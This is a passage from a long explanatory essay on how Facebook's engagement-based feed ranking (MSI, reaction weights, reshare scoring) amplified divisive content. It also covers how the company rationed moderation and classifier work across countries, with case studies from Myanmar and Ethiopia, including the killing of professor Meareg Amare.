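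Before the change, the school photograph scores 200 + 50 + 5 + 5 = 260 and the enraging false story scores 40 + 100 + 20 + 40 = 200, so the photograph ranks higher. After the change, the same user behaviour gives the photograph 200 + 50 + 25 + 150 = 425 and the false story 40 + 100 + 100 + 1,200 = 1,440, more than three times as much. Of the false story's points, 1,200 come from the argument in the comments, including comments by people pointing out that the story is false.

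The multipliers were a real safeguard. If only strangers were arguing under the false story, its score would drop to 432, about the same as a photograph that friends had liked. It would score 720 if the argument were in a shared group, and the full 1,440 if it were among friends. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had counted before, and that the company had tested three versions on some users. That is accurate but incomplete, because a comment worth thirty likes can reverse the order of two posts.

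### The angry face

In late 2017, according to a news story that Canal Meio reproduces, an employee asked colleagues whether giving reactions a fivefold weight would favour controversy. The employee suggested that a post about buying a coffee would get a few likes, while a headline about one politician punching another would get angry faces and perhaps five times the distribution. Colleagues answered that this was possible.

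In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five times that of a like to four times, so a "haha" still counted as much as a "love". By November 2019 its researchers had found that angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news than on other posts about politics or health. In a note that December, staff wrote that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

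Staff proposed weighting reactions differently, but managers dropped the idea at the last minute. "The voice of caution won out," an employee wrote, because the company did not want to pass judgement on emotions. That reason was respectable, because another employee had pointed out that protest against corrupt governments may depend on posts that make people angry, and people in Myanmar had many reasons to be angry. But Facebook had already made a judgement when it weighted a reaction as four likes.

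In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to one and a half likes, then in September set the angry face to zero. Data scientists found that users afterwards saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. Facebook changed other weights at about the same time (a comment consisting of a single full stop no longer counted), and these changes may have contributed. In the invented example, setting the angry face to zero takes only 100 points from the false story and leaves it far ahead. Reactions probably mattered more on the real site than in the example, because clicking a face is easier than writing a comment, though users clicked the angry one only about 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes.

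### Points for reshares that haven't happened yet

Another part of the score looked beyond the viewer. Staff called it downstream MSI. It estimated how much commenting and resharing a post would set off further down the chain if this viewer passed it on. An employee who was leaving the company in December 2020 set out the structure in notes collected in Facebook's *Political Influences on Content Policy*. Simplified, it was

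score = a × (value from this viewer + b × value expected further down the chain).

When Facebook demotes a post, it lowers *a*. Removing the reshare term means setting *b* to zero.

Suppose a woman's cousin posts a birthday photo worth 30 points from her own likely response and 5 from responses further down the chain. A rumour is worth 10 points from her, because it doesn't interest her much, and 60 from further down, because it will interest some of her contacts. If *b*, the weight on points from further down the chain, is 0.5, the photo scores 32.5 and the rumour 40, so she sees the rumour first. If *b* is zero, the photo comes first, with 30 points to the rumour's 10. Halving the rumour's score would also put the photo first, but only if the software had recognised the rumour as harmful.

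This term favoured provocation because a story about an enemy can appeal to anyone who shares that enemy, whereas a birthday photo means little to people who don't know the child. The story's eventual readers have often never met its author and can't judge whether to believe it. Staff wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". The available reporting on those memos gives no percentages, so the size of the difference isn't public.

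The departing employee doubted that the term needed a special penalty. If the software classified a post as likely false, it would also demote the post in the feeds of the woman's friends, so a good model would already predict fewer reshares. The employee called this a theoretical best case. It also assumes that Facebook could recognise false posts, which it mostly couldn't do in Burmese. In tests on posts about politics and health, false content spread less when Facebook reduced the term, which suggested that the penalty did help.

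### What publishers and parties said

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new formula rewarded division. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Meanwhile, the company's pieces on animals and self-care struggled. Peretti had a business interest in the complaint, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. But that November a Facebook researcher checked BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and found that links with more negative comments also got more clicks. This is a correlation, and upsetting news may attract both.

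Political parties made a similar complaint to Facebook researchers who toured Europe before the 2019 elections there. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new formula. Spanish parties said they attacked opponents harshly because those attacks worked best. The researchers heard much the same from parties in Taiwan and India.

A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in Stars and Stripes (2021), checked this for Poland, with mixed results. Dominik Batorski, who co-founded a Polish analytics firm, found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, as the parties had said. But one of the two main parties, Civic Platform, had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and its rival, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski could see only official pages, and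 much of the abuse appeared elsewhere. Facebook probably did give parties an incentive to post negative content, but some of their explanations for their own behaviour seem self-serving. The far-right Confederation party did well on Facebook both before and after the company cut the weight of the angry face.

Facebook staff worried about more than ranking, and some of their concerns predated MSI. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) describes a 2016 presentation on Germany by the company sociologist Monica Lee, the source of the estimate that 64% of people who joined extremist groups did so through Facebook's suggestions. Lee found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. A small number of very active users had an outsized influence in these groups, most of which were private or secret,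 according to Fox Business' *Facebook knows it encourages division, top executives nixed solutions*. The 64% figure covers group suggestions, not the order of posts in a feed, and like the figure for Wirathu's video, it lacks a comparison with harmless material.

An internal presentation from May 2018, "Is Ranking Good?", criticized ranking for removing the downside of having bad friends (quoted in Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022, *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*). It argued that users can accept anyone because the software will hide the dull ones. People therefore collect contacts they don't care about, which gives bad posts more ways to spread. Commenters disagreed, and the presenter accepted that people use Facebook less as soon as ranking is switched off. If the argument is right, the growth team's push for more friends and the ranking team's work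 made each other's side effects worse.

### What happened to the fixes

Staff proposed many changes between 2019 and 2020. The table lists the better documented ones.

| Date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Demote posts with an unusual share of angry reactions | Adopted, with unknown scope and effect |
| April 2019 | Limit reshares from people the viewer doesn't know | Later adopted in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia |
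| Late 2019 | Give angry reactions less weight than loving ones | Refused |
| Spring 2020 | Remove the reshare term for posts on politics and health | Adopted |
| April 2020 | Remove the reshare term for everything else | Refused, though tests could go ahead |
| July 2020 | Change which groups Facebook recommends | Refused |
| September 2020 | Cut the angry reaction to zero | Adopted |

The April 2020 refusal is the most revealing because there is an account of how the decision was made. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, presented the proposal to Zuckerberg and then summarized the meeting for colleagues. He was open to a test, but, in her words, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

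The condition was hard to meet. MSI counted reshares and the comments under them, so a change that slowed resharing would tend to lower MSI even if every lost reshare had been false. Staff were arguing that MSI was a faulty measure, but their proposal had to pass a test based on MSI. The departing employee noticed a related problem further down the organisation. Facebook still judged engineers' experiments on total engagement, including reshares, so an engineer who found a way around a penalty on clickbait would get good results.

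Facebook was willing to adjust MSI when usage was at stake. In April 2018 staff found that the metric was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day. By the end of September the company had picked 11 countries where it would balance MSI with more video. Changes to reduce harm took longer. By April 2020, more than two years after MSI began, Facebook was making some in a few countries, including Myanmar and Ethiopia.

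Political concerns, as well as engagement, stood in the way of ranking changes. According to the departing employee's notes, public policy staff, whose job included keeping politicians happy, reviewed significant changes to ranking and recommendations. The group recommendations change in July 2020 failed explicitly because it might upset political actors during the American election. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* gives a similar account. Facebook has denied withholding News Feed changes because of their effect on any one party, and a commenter on the notes thought the real danger was too much interference with speech. A refusal to change the ranking therefore isn't by itself evidence that the company chose growth.

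In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, its vice-president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. Critics had made similar arguments since 2018.

### Meta's answer

Facebook objected to the coverage at once. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to the company's leaders (Clegg, 2021). John Pinette, Facebook's vice-president of communications, said that a "curated selection out of millions of documents" couldn't support fair conclusions, The Logic reported.

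Pinette's objection is fair when applied to how often Facebook ignored its staff. Haugen chose what to copy, and a fix that managers blocked would have interested her more than one that everyone approved in a week, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate from her files. The objection is much weaker against the weights and test results, which other documents would not change. Dani Lever, a spokeswoman, confirmed that the angry reaction still had a weight of zero in October 2021.

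Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook deliberately pushed angry posts, because advertisers don't want to appear beside them. But the staff who criticised MSI mostly described an unintended side effect that the company was slow to correct. Advertisers' dislike of angry posts also does not show that the feed contained few of them. Facebook's *You and the Algorithm* (2021) rejects the idea that users are powerless victims of a machine, although Facebook sets the ranking weights.

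Facebook also used ranking to reduce the spread of harmful posts, but the posts its formula had boosted most escaped the effect. In the company's defense, Lever said it reduced the distribution of posts that drew a disproportionate share of angry reactions, and Backstrom said a team tracked abuse of the formula and tried to limit it. In 2019, however, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." An average post scored a few hundred, while a few reached a billion. A standard demotion halved the score, so a score of a billion would have to be halved more than twenty times to reach the average.

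### A test for countries at risk

Removing the reshare term for politics and health worked less well outside the richer countries. Facebook's software had to recognise that a post was about one of those subjects, and staff knew that it missed many such posts in what they called At-Risk Countries. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a later staff post, proposed measures that didn't depend on analysing a post's content.

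The team wanted to compare three measures. One slowed down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares. Another showed posts less widely once they were at least two reshares from the original. The last removed the reshare term from the ranking formula for every post, whatever its subject. The experiment would cover 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States for a month, with 3% divided among the measures and 1% as a control group. Staff would measure inflammatory posts, misinformation, meaningful social interactions (MSI) and the number of visits.

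The team's reasoning applied directly to places like Myanmar. These measures could catch harmful posts where Facebook had few fact-checkers and poor classifiers, without requiring anyone to judge individual posts. The team wrote that in earlier crises the measures had reached more of the content that might lead to violence than any other tool, but it intended them for emergencies.

A colleague asked whether there was evidence from the at-risk countries, since the research linked in the post covered only the United States. The reply mentioned good results from limiting long reshare chains in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, as well as some analysis for India and Indonesia, and said the experiment would provide more robust data.

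## 2018–2021: Which countries and languages got safety work

Staff aimed the reshare experiment at countries where Facebook's software still missed many harmful posts. After 2017 the company hired far more reviewers and built far more software, and had to decide which countries and languages would get them.

### What changed in Myanmar

Facebook had more than 60 people reviewing posts in Burmese by June 2018 (Su 2018, *Update on Myanmar*) and 99 by November (Warofka 2018, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*). With 99 reviewers, there was one for roughly every 200,000 of the country's 18–20 million users, compared with one for about every 1.9 million in 2015.

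Facebook also got better at finding hate speech before users reported it. In the last quarter of 2017, the company itself found only 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar. That share rose to 63% by the third quarter of 2018, when Facebook acted on about 64,000 posts and comments. Like the company's worldwide figures, these percentages leave out posts that nobody found.

Su attributed the low number of user reports partly to fonts. Over 90% of phones in Myanmar used the Zawgyi font, and their owners couldn't properly read Facebook's help pages, which were in Unicode. Facebook stopped offering Zawgyi to new users. It also began removing false stories that could lead to imminent violence, starting with Myanmar, Sri Lanka, India, Cameroon and the Central African Republic.

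Facebook's best-known step was its ban on Min Aung Hlaing and other military figures in August 2018. It removed 52 pages that day, 46 of which posed as independent news and opinion outlets. Facebook (2018) said it had removed those 46 for this deception, not for their posts. In December it removed another 425 pages, 17 groups and 135 accounts that it linked to the military. Investigators can enforce a rule against deception by looking at who runs a page, which makes the rule useful where few reviewers read the language.

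BSR, the consultancy that assessed Facebook's conduct in Myanmar, had recommended a separate human rights policy, and the company adopted one in 2021. By then it had also set up the Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews some of its decisions on posts. The Board can overrule Facebook on individual posts but not on how many people the company employs to read Burmese.

### Election tiers and the list of countries at risk

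At the end of 2019, the staff responsible for preventing harm met to plan for the coming year's elections. Platformer's *The tier list* describes how they sorted countries into tiers.

| Tier | Countries | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" that watched the network continuously, dashboards, warnings to local election officials |
| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Much the same, with less help enforcing the rules and warnings only around the election |
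| Two | 22 more | Protection without war rooms |
| Three | Everywhere else | A response only if content moderators passed something up |

In 2019, Facebook also began to rank countries by their risk of violence. According to Sissons and Isaac (2021) in *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk*, staff revised this ranking every six months, using more than 60 outside sources on matters such as past conflict and the chance of atrocities. Staff also considered how many people in a country used Facebook and how fast that number was growing.

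A country could therefore be outside the top election tiers and still rank high for violence, as Myanmar and Ethiopia did. In the best-served countries, Facebook translated its rules into the official languages, built classifiers and had staff ready around the clock to deal with hoaxes and incitement. But a high ranking didn't guarantee any of this. In 2020 Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia were all in the highest risk group, and none had a classifier for misinformation. Ethiopia had none for hate speech either. A project to place language experts in priority countries had reached six of ten "tier one" countries by that December and no "tier two" countries. (With ten countries in tier one, this was apparently a different list from the one for elections.)

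Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, defended the ranking to Platformer. She said that under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should deal with harms according to their scale, their severity and whether an effective remedy is possible. This supports having a ranking, since no company can do everything at once, but it gives less support to Facebook's criteria, because the company also said that it chose where to deploy AI partly by market size, according to TechCentral. Market size may be a rough guide to how many people a failure could hurt, but using it would rank a small country at risk of mass killing lower than it should be.

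Facebook didn't publish the tiers, so outsiders couldn't check them. When a British MP asked Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, which tier the United Kingdom was in, she said she would see if she could find out (Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021).

### What happens without a classifier

To build a classifier, people who know the language must read thousands of posts and mark each one as hateful or not. Engineers then train a model on these posts to estimate how likely a new post is to break the rules. If the probability is high, Facebook can delete the post or send it to a reviewer. If it is lower, Facebook can show the post to fewer people while somebody checks it. Sissons and Isaac say the company may reduce a post's reach less if it has a 25% chance of being hate speech than if it has a 50% chance.

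If nobody has marked any posts in a language, the model can't estimate whether a new one is hateful, so the software can neither delete hateful posts nor limit their spread. The feed ranks them like any other post, and Facebook has to rely on users to report them and on reviewers who can read the language. Reviewers' past decisions are also a convenient source of marked posts, so a classifier is likely to take longer to build for a language with few reviewers.

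User reporting often failed too. Facebook had about five million users in Afghanistan, where one of its own studies found mistranslations even on the pages explaining how to report hate speech, according to a Financial Times article in the NZ Herald. In January 2021 an internal note found that staff had translated only a few of the hate speech reporting categories into Pashto, one of the country's two main languages, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*. The Inverell Times' *Facebook language gaps curb hate screening* reported that the company also had no list of Afghan slurs from which to build even a simple filter.

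Meanwhile Facebook was making it harder to report hate speech. A May 2019 staff note quoted by Platformer announced new hurdles for users and said the company would automatically close some reports, such as those about posts few people had seen. The change had a reasonable purpose, since reviewers had found that 75% of hate speech reports concerned posts that broke no rule. The note also said the company was over its budget for outside reviewers and would have to use fewer of them. If the hurdles applied everywhere, they did the most damage in languages without classifiers, where Facebook relied almost entirely on users' reports to find hate speech.

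Once a country had become a priority, building a classifier and improving enforcement typically took a year. In another note, staff recommended building classifiers for countries with continuing violence and using emergency measures for temporary violence. This makes sense for a small team, but it's hard to know at the start of a war whether it will be short.

India was in the top election tier but still had gaps in safety work. Facebook researchers studying anti-Muslim posts there wrote that much of this content was "never flagged or actioned" because the company lacked classifiers for Hindi and Bengali, which more than 600 million people speak. The company told KVIA that it had added hate speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020. The study is undated, so it may describe the period before those additions.

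Classifiers also make mistakes. Moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time, according to an internal report cited by The Inverell Times. This presumably means that 77% of such flags were wrong. In the Middle East, the company relied too heavily on automatic filters, and journalists and activists complained that it was censoring them. A quickly built classifier for a language could do harm if a government is hunting critics who use that language.

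### Five views in ten thousand

Even with classifiers, Facebook removed only a small share of hate speech. A March 2021 note estimated the share at 3–5%, and at 0.6% for violent content. Another memo suggested the company might never get beyond 10–20%, because software interprets context poorly.

Facebook answered that it should be judged on prevalence, the share of all views that go to hate speech. It put this at 0.05% and said it had halved the figure in nine months. Prevalence is a reasonable measure in one way, because a hateful post that nobody sees does little harm. But a worldwide average can hide much higher rates in countries with few users. Myanmar had less than 1% of Facebook's users, so even if people there had seen hate speech at ten times the average rate, the worldwide figure would still have rounded to 0.05%.

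Averages can also hide heavy exposure within a country. Suppose 10,000 people each look at 100 posts a day, and 500 of those million views are of hate speech. If the 500 views are spread evenly, each person sees one hateful post about every twenty days. If ten people account for all of them, each sees fifty a day. Former Facebook data scientist Sophie Zhang told the British parliamentary committee that the company should count the people who see very large amounts of such material, because they are the ones it may radicalise.

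### Eighty-seven per cent for the United States

According to Business Insider, Facebook employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling and removing false or misleading posts, including 2.8 million hours on content posted in the United States. That left about 13% for the rest of the world. This is the most quoted figure about Facebook's priorities, but it covers only misinformation, not hate speech.

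Sources describe the split differently. The Financial Times called it a budget for developing detection algorithms. According to the International Crisis Group, Haugen said that 87% of the spending went on English speakers. The Washington Post report that appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* (2021) found a 2020 summary with a split of 84% to 16%. The figure in hours is the most concrete, but none of these figures covers all of Facebook's safety spending, although people often present them as if they did.

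The hours also leave out fact-checking organisations that are neither employees nor contractors. Facebook (2021) told an American senator that it worked with 80 of them in over 60 languages, so the true gap was probably smaller. 2020 was also unusual because the United States had a presidential election and much false information about Covid-19. Mizzima reported that Nick Clegg told a conference in Lisbon that the company had put "significant resources" into fragile countries but needed to do more.

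Still, no plausible correction would make the split even. Americans made up about 10% of Facebook's daily users, according to the campaign group Ranking Digital Rights (2021). Each American user therefore got about 60 times as much of this work as a user elsewhere by the hours figure, or about 47 times as much by the Post's figure.

### Sophie Zhang's spare time

Zhang joined Facebook in January 2018 to work on fake likes and spam. In her spare time she also looked for politicians who used fake accounts on their own citizens. In Honduras, an employee of the president was openly running thousands of them. She told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021) that Facebook took nine months to begin an investigation and eleven and a half to remove the accounts, which came back immediately. She had briefed Guy Rosen, the vice-president responsible for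 integrity. She said everyone agreed that the situation was terrible, but not on how much priority to give it.

She found a similar network that Azerbaijan's government used to harass the opposition. In *The Facebook loophole that lets world leaders deceive and harass their citizens*, Wong (2021) drew on internal records of more than 30 cases in 25 countries. Wong concluded that Facebook had let major abuses continue in poor, small and non-Western countries while it dealt with cases that affected wealthy countries or attracted the press.

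Zhang's explanation was that Facebook mostly investigated when an outsider complained. An outsider could threaten to go to a newspaper, while an employee who found a problem alone had no such leverage. A government running fake accounts won't report itself, and a small country may have nobody else with the right contacts. The October 2018 removals in Myanmar fit this explanation, since Facebook thanked The New York Times for sharing its findings on the army's celebrity pages.

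Facebook fired Zhang in 2020. She told Ortutay (2021), in *Facebook whistleblower*, that her managers had lost patience and that she was underperforming because the work she cared about wasn't her job. Facebook has not disputed her facts, but said it "fundamentally" disagreed with her account of its priorities. It said specialised teams had taken down more than 150 networks, about half of them domestic operations in Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Zhang compared this response to being asked whether you washed the dishes yesterday and replying that you always prioritise the dishes. Ten days after Zhang's testimony, a member of the same committee asked Davis about Honduras. She said she couldn't comment on that case, but that staff dealt with most problems within 48 hours.

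Zhang was a junior employee, and she saw fake accounts rather than hate speech, which she believes comes mostly from real people. She doubted that Facebook had kept the Honduran accounts for engagement, because they produced a tiny part of its traffic. She thought Facebook had given the problem low priority and was perhaps reluctant to offend a president. Her evidence therefore supports the charge that Facebook neglected abuse, but not that it tolerated abuse for profit.

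### Money, language skills and attention

If growth and revenue alone had decided where safety work went, it should roughly have followed the users or the money. It followed neither.

| | United States (with Canada for revenue) | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users, about 2021 | about 10% | about 90% |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2021 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Hours spent on misinformation, 2020 | 87% | 13% |

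The revenue shares, from Digital Planet's *The saviour complex of Facebook's critics*, imply that a North American user brought in about eight times as much money as a user elsewhere. That is far less than the 47- to 60-fold gap in misinformation work. The regions and dates don't match exactly, but a difference this large probably needs another explanation. Zhang's account would predict it, because American politicians and journalists could embarrass or regulate the company and those in most other countries couldn't.

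Cost does not explain the smallest gaps well. Davis said that Facebook had spent $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and would spend $5 billion in 2021. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, put revenue over the same years at about $275 billion, so safety and security took a little under 5% of it. A hundred Burmese-speaking reviewers would have earned $1.2 million a year, about 0.02% of the planned 2021 spending.

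According to Zhang, managers also told employees who raised this that even a company with infinite money can't multiply its staff by ten overnight, because training takes time. She believed this for a while, but later reasoned that a company so short of trained people would try harder to keep them. Myanmar is also evidence against the managers' explanation, since Facebook hired far more Burmese reviewers once it was under pressure. Finding people with the right language skills may be a real constraint for some smaller languages, but it can't be the main one for Hindi and Bengali. Technical difficulty is a more convincing explanation for the lack of classifiers, which need many examples, than for the lack of a reporting form, which needs a translator.

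Facebook's growth culture explains why it expanded into new languages before it could moderate them. It supported posts in 110 languages but could review them in only 70, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which cites Haugen's claim that the company usually added a language to its moderation during a crisis. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech, told KVIA that translating the rules and developing AI takes time, but companies tend to do it after entering a market, "once the problems crop up".

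Facebook could have waited, or offered a plainer product in languages it couldn't moderate, with fewer suggested groups and shorter chains of reshares. Neither option would have required hiring more speakers of those languages. The company had tools for reducing the spread of posts, and Clegg said it had recently used them in Bangladesh and Afghanistan, but it treated them as emergency measures. There is a case for that caution, because these tools also slow the spread of protesters' posts. Zhang was wary of letting regulators order such limits, since Russia's government could use the same power against demonstrators.

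In October 2021, the day before most of the stories about the leaked documents appeared, Facebook added to Sissons and Isaac's article a sentence listing languages in which it automatically searched for hate speech. The list included Burmese and the Ethiopian languages Amharic and Oromo, but not Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, which had been at war for almost a year.

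## 2019–2023: Facebook and the war in northern Ethiopia

The claim that Facebook helps to cause mass violence is harder to support in Ethiopia than in Myanmar, because so few Ethiopians used it. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) cites an estimate of 6.4 million users in 2021, about one Ethiopian in twenty, up from 3.3 million in 2017. Only a fifth of the population was online. Myanmar, with less than half Ethiopia's population, had about three times as many Facebook users.

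Those few users had influence out of proportion to their number. Befekadu Hailu, who runs the Ethiopian digital rights group CARD, told Amnesty that the country lacked strong media and that journalists got their information from Facebook. The war made this worse. The government cut off phones and the internet in Tigray a day after it announced its offensive in November 2020, and kept the region offline for nearly two years. Experts told Facebook's Oversight Board that Ethiopian media hardly covered the areas where people were fighting. A rumour on Facebook could therefore become the only news of a battle and spread by word of mouth to people without phones.

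The shutdown also meant that most people in Tigray could neither read nor answer what others wrote about them on Facebook. The site was most dangerous for Tigrayans living in other parts of Ethiopia, whose neighbours were still online.

### Warnings before the war

In October 2019 Jawar Mohammed, an opposition politician from the Oromo, Ethiopia's largest ethnic group, posted on Facebook that the government wanted to withdraw his police guard and that his life was in danger. About 1,000 supporters gathered at his house, and protests spread across the Oromia region. In two days, security forces and rival groups killed 86 people. Jawar then posted an appeal to clear the roads and make peace, and the violence stopped soon afterwards. This is good evidence of Facebook's influence in Ethiopia but poor evidence about its algorithm, because his followers would have looked for news of him however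 Facebook ranked posts.

In 2019 CARD arranged a meeting between Facebook's East Africa team and 20 activists, who complained that the site showed them content they didn't like. According to Befekadu, a Facebook official replied that people see what they interact with, so "you determine the algorithm". A Tigrayan activist whom Amnesty calls Hadush also met the team that year, and says he wept as he told them that Ethiopia was heading for war. Both men gave these accounts in 2023, and hindsight may have influenced their memories.

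David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, visited Ethiopia in December 2019. In a written warning before the war, he urged Facebook to review its effects on human rights there regularly and to consider opening an office. As a first step, he wanted social media companies to set up a fast channel for local groups to report the most worrying posts.

On 29 June 2020 gunmen killed Hachalu Hundessa, a popular Oromo singer and activist, for reasons that remain unclear. Facebook users called for revenge, particularly against the Amhara, Ethiopia's second-largest ethnic group, whom some posts called "settlers". Mob attacks and the police crackdown killed at least 177 people. The government shut down the internet on 30 June and kept it off for three weeks, so Facebook could have contributed to the violence only at the start. Soon afterwards the company translated its rules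 into Oromo and Amharic, the federal government's working language, for the first time.

In July 2020 a group of civil society organisations asked Facebook to stop its algorithms from boosting incitement in Ethiopia, temporarily change its sharing functions and assess its impact on human rights. In October, three weeks before the war began, the company answered that it had "researched, built and deployed multiple interventions" there.

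### What Facebook had in place

Ethiopia was already in Facebook's highest risk group, as Platformer reported, but most of the company's safety work there came after the war began.

| Date | Facebook's safety work for Ethiopia |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Staff find "significant gaps" in the data they use to spot trouble |
| Mid-2020 | First translation of the rules into Amharic and Oromo |
| 2020 | No hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo |
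| First half of 2021 | Amharic and Oromo on the priority list for automatic detection |
| July 2021 | Amharic classifier in use |
| October 2021 | Automatic searches for hate speech in Amharic and Oromo, but not Tigrinya |
| November 2021 | Meta announces a limit on long reshare chains |
| December 2021 | Meta reports having reviewers for Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali |

In a 2021 document, staff called the risk of violence in Ethiopia "dire" and scored the company's capacity to handle inciting posts there at zero out of three.

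The contractor Sama, which reviewed posts for Facebook in Nairobi from 2019, employed about 25 people for Ethiopia. That was one reviewer for every 256,000 of the country's 6.4 million users, not much worse than the one for every 200,000 in Myanmar after Facebook admitted its failures there. But the reviewers had little say over the rules. One of them, Taye, told Amnesty that when reviewers noticed a new term being used to incite violence, they told an analyst, who told specialists in Ireland, and an answer could take months. Reviewers also complained that they had to deal with each post in under a minute, though Sama denies setting any time limit.

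User reports were of limited help. In 2021 staff found that people in Ethiopia were less likely than those in any other at-risk country to finish a report they had started. The company blamed poor digital skills, although its forms were confusing and it lacked reporting tools in local languages.

Facebook also set up a special operations centre for the elections in June 2021 and another in September to monitor events after the vote. It closed each centre in the month it opened, according to the Oversight Board's *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo*, though a separate crisis team continued to meet weekly. Some of the most dangerous posts of the war appeared in October.

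### "Soft actions"

Besides deleting harmful posts, Facebook could leave them up but reduce their reach, for example by ranking them lower or limiting how far people could reshare them. Staff called these measures "soft actions."

In April 2020 the team working on soft actions took its proposals to Mark Zuckerberg. TIME describes one that would have reduced the reach of pages that built an audience by reposting viral content and then often turned to misinformation or scams. Another would have dropped the reshare term from the ranking formula. Zuckerberg was willing to test this change but not to launch it if it materially reduced MSI, the company's engagement score.

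The memo about this meeting suggests that Facebook was protecting its engagement score, MSI, from soft actions, rather than choosing them over deletion to protect the score. Deleting some hateful posts in one country would barely move a worldwide score, whereas a soft action that altered every user's feed could lower it noticeably.

A 2019 experiment suggests that this protection had little effect on how much people used Facebook. An employee tested a limit on reshares and found that it reduced several kinds of harm, including the spread of calls to violence. It also lowered MSI, which counts reshares, but other core measures of engagement did not change. The employee recommended the limit for emergencies and suggested that a weak version could become permanent.

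Amnesty treats the April 2020 memo as evidence that Zuckerberg stopped measures that could have protected Ethiopians. This goes a little too far, because the memo names Ethiopia as a place where Facebook would temporarily try such measures, and staff later reported good results from limits on resharing there. The memo is better evidence that Facebook treated protection as a temporary exception. In November 2021 Meta announced that it was limiting posts in Ethiopia that had passed through more than two reshares. It isn't public whether an earlier limit had been running since 2020. Amnesty asked Meta what emergency measures it had used there, but Meta did not answer that question.

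Facebook gave American users more attention. In September 2020, before the presidential election, staff planned to check the most popular posts in the United States every day and find out why the software had boosted the risky ones. A colleague suggested doing the same in at-risk countries, including Ethiopia, because the company's defences there were "much weaker".

### Weeds, hyenas and the "junta"

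On 18 July 2021 Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, vowed on Facebook to crush the Tigrayan rebels, whom he called "weeds" and a "cancer". Two days later Alice Wairimu Nderitu, the UN's special adviser on the prevention of genocide, condemned such language from Ethiopian leaders and armed groups. People shared Abiy's post more than 8,000 times, and it was still online in October 2023.

Facebook's hate speech rules protect people from attacks on their ethnicity, but Abiy's stated target was an armed enemy. He had used "daytime hyenas" for leaders of the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) before the war, and officials used "junta" for the same party. Other people then applied both terms to Tigrayans in general. A classifier that flagged every "junta" would have caught a great deal of ordinary political argument, while one that ignored the word would have missed threats against someone's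 neighbours. Telling the threats from the argument required people who knew how the word's use had changed that month, and Taye's account suggests that their knowledge reached the company slowly.

Facebook did remove some posts by prominent users. It deleted one in which Abiy told citizens to take up any weapon and "bury" the advancing Tigrayan forces. In October 2021 it removed a post in which the activist Dejene Assefa, who had over 120,000 followers, wrote that the war was with "your neighbour". By then people had shared the post nearly 900 times.

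Tigrayan forces and their supporters used the site too. In the Tigray Communication Affairs Bureau case, which Meta referred in February 2022, the Oversight Board upheld the removal of a post that threatened violence. Lucy Kassa, an Ethiopian journalist who had to flee the country, told Amnesty that government supporters and TPLF supporters each attacked her when she reported their side's crimes. After one report in May 2021, a pro-government account with more than 200,000 followers posted her photograph and called for her arrest.

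### Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region. On 9 October 2021 an anonymous Facebook page called "BDU Staff", with over 50,000 followers, posted his photograph and claimed that he had carried out abuses and was hiding at the university. The next day it posted his photograph again and named his neighbourhood. It accused him of helping with massacres and with TPLF military raids, and of stealing large sums of money. One commenter asked why people were wasting time writing on Facebook instead of going to get him at his house.

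His son Abrham reported the posts repeatedly from 14 October, trying several categories on the reporting form. Some of Facebook's trusted partners, local groups that could flag posts through a special channel, also raised them, including in two video meetings that month. Business Insider reported in 2023 that the company agreed only to monitor the posts. One partner recalled staff saying, "We are not arbiters of the truth."

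On 3 November a group of men followed Meareg home from the university and shot him outside his house. They threatened anyone who tried to help him, and he lay in the street for seven hours. Six days later Meta published an article about its work to protect people in Ethiopia. On 11 November Abrham received the first reply to his reports. He says one of the posts stayed up until December 2022.

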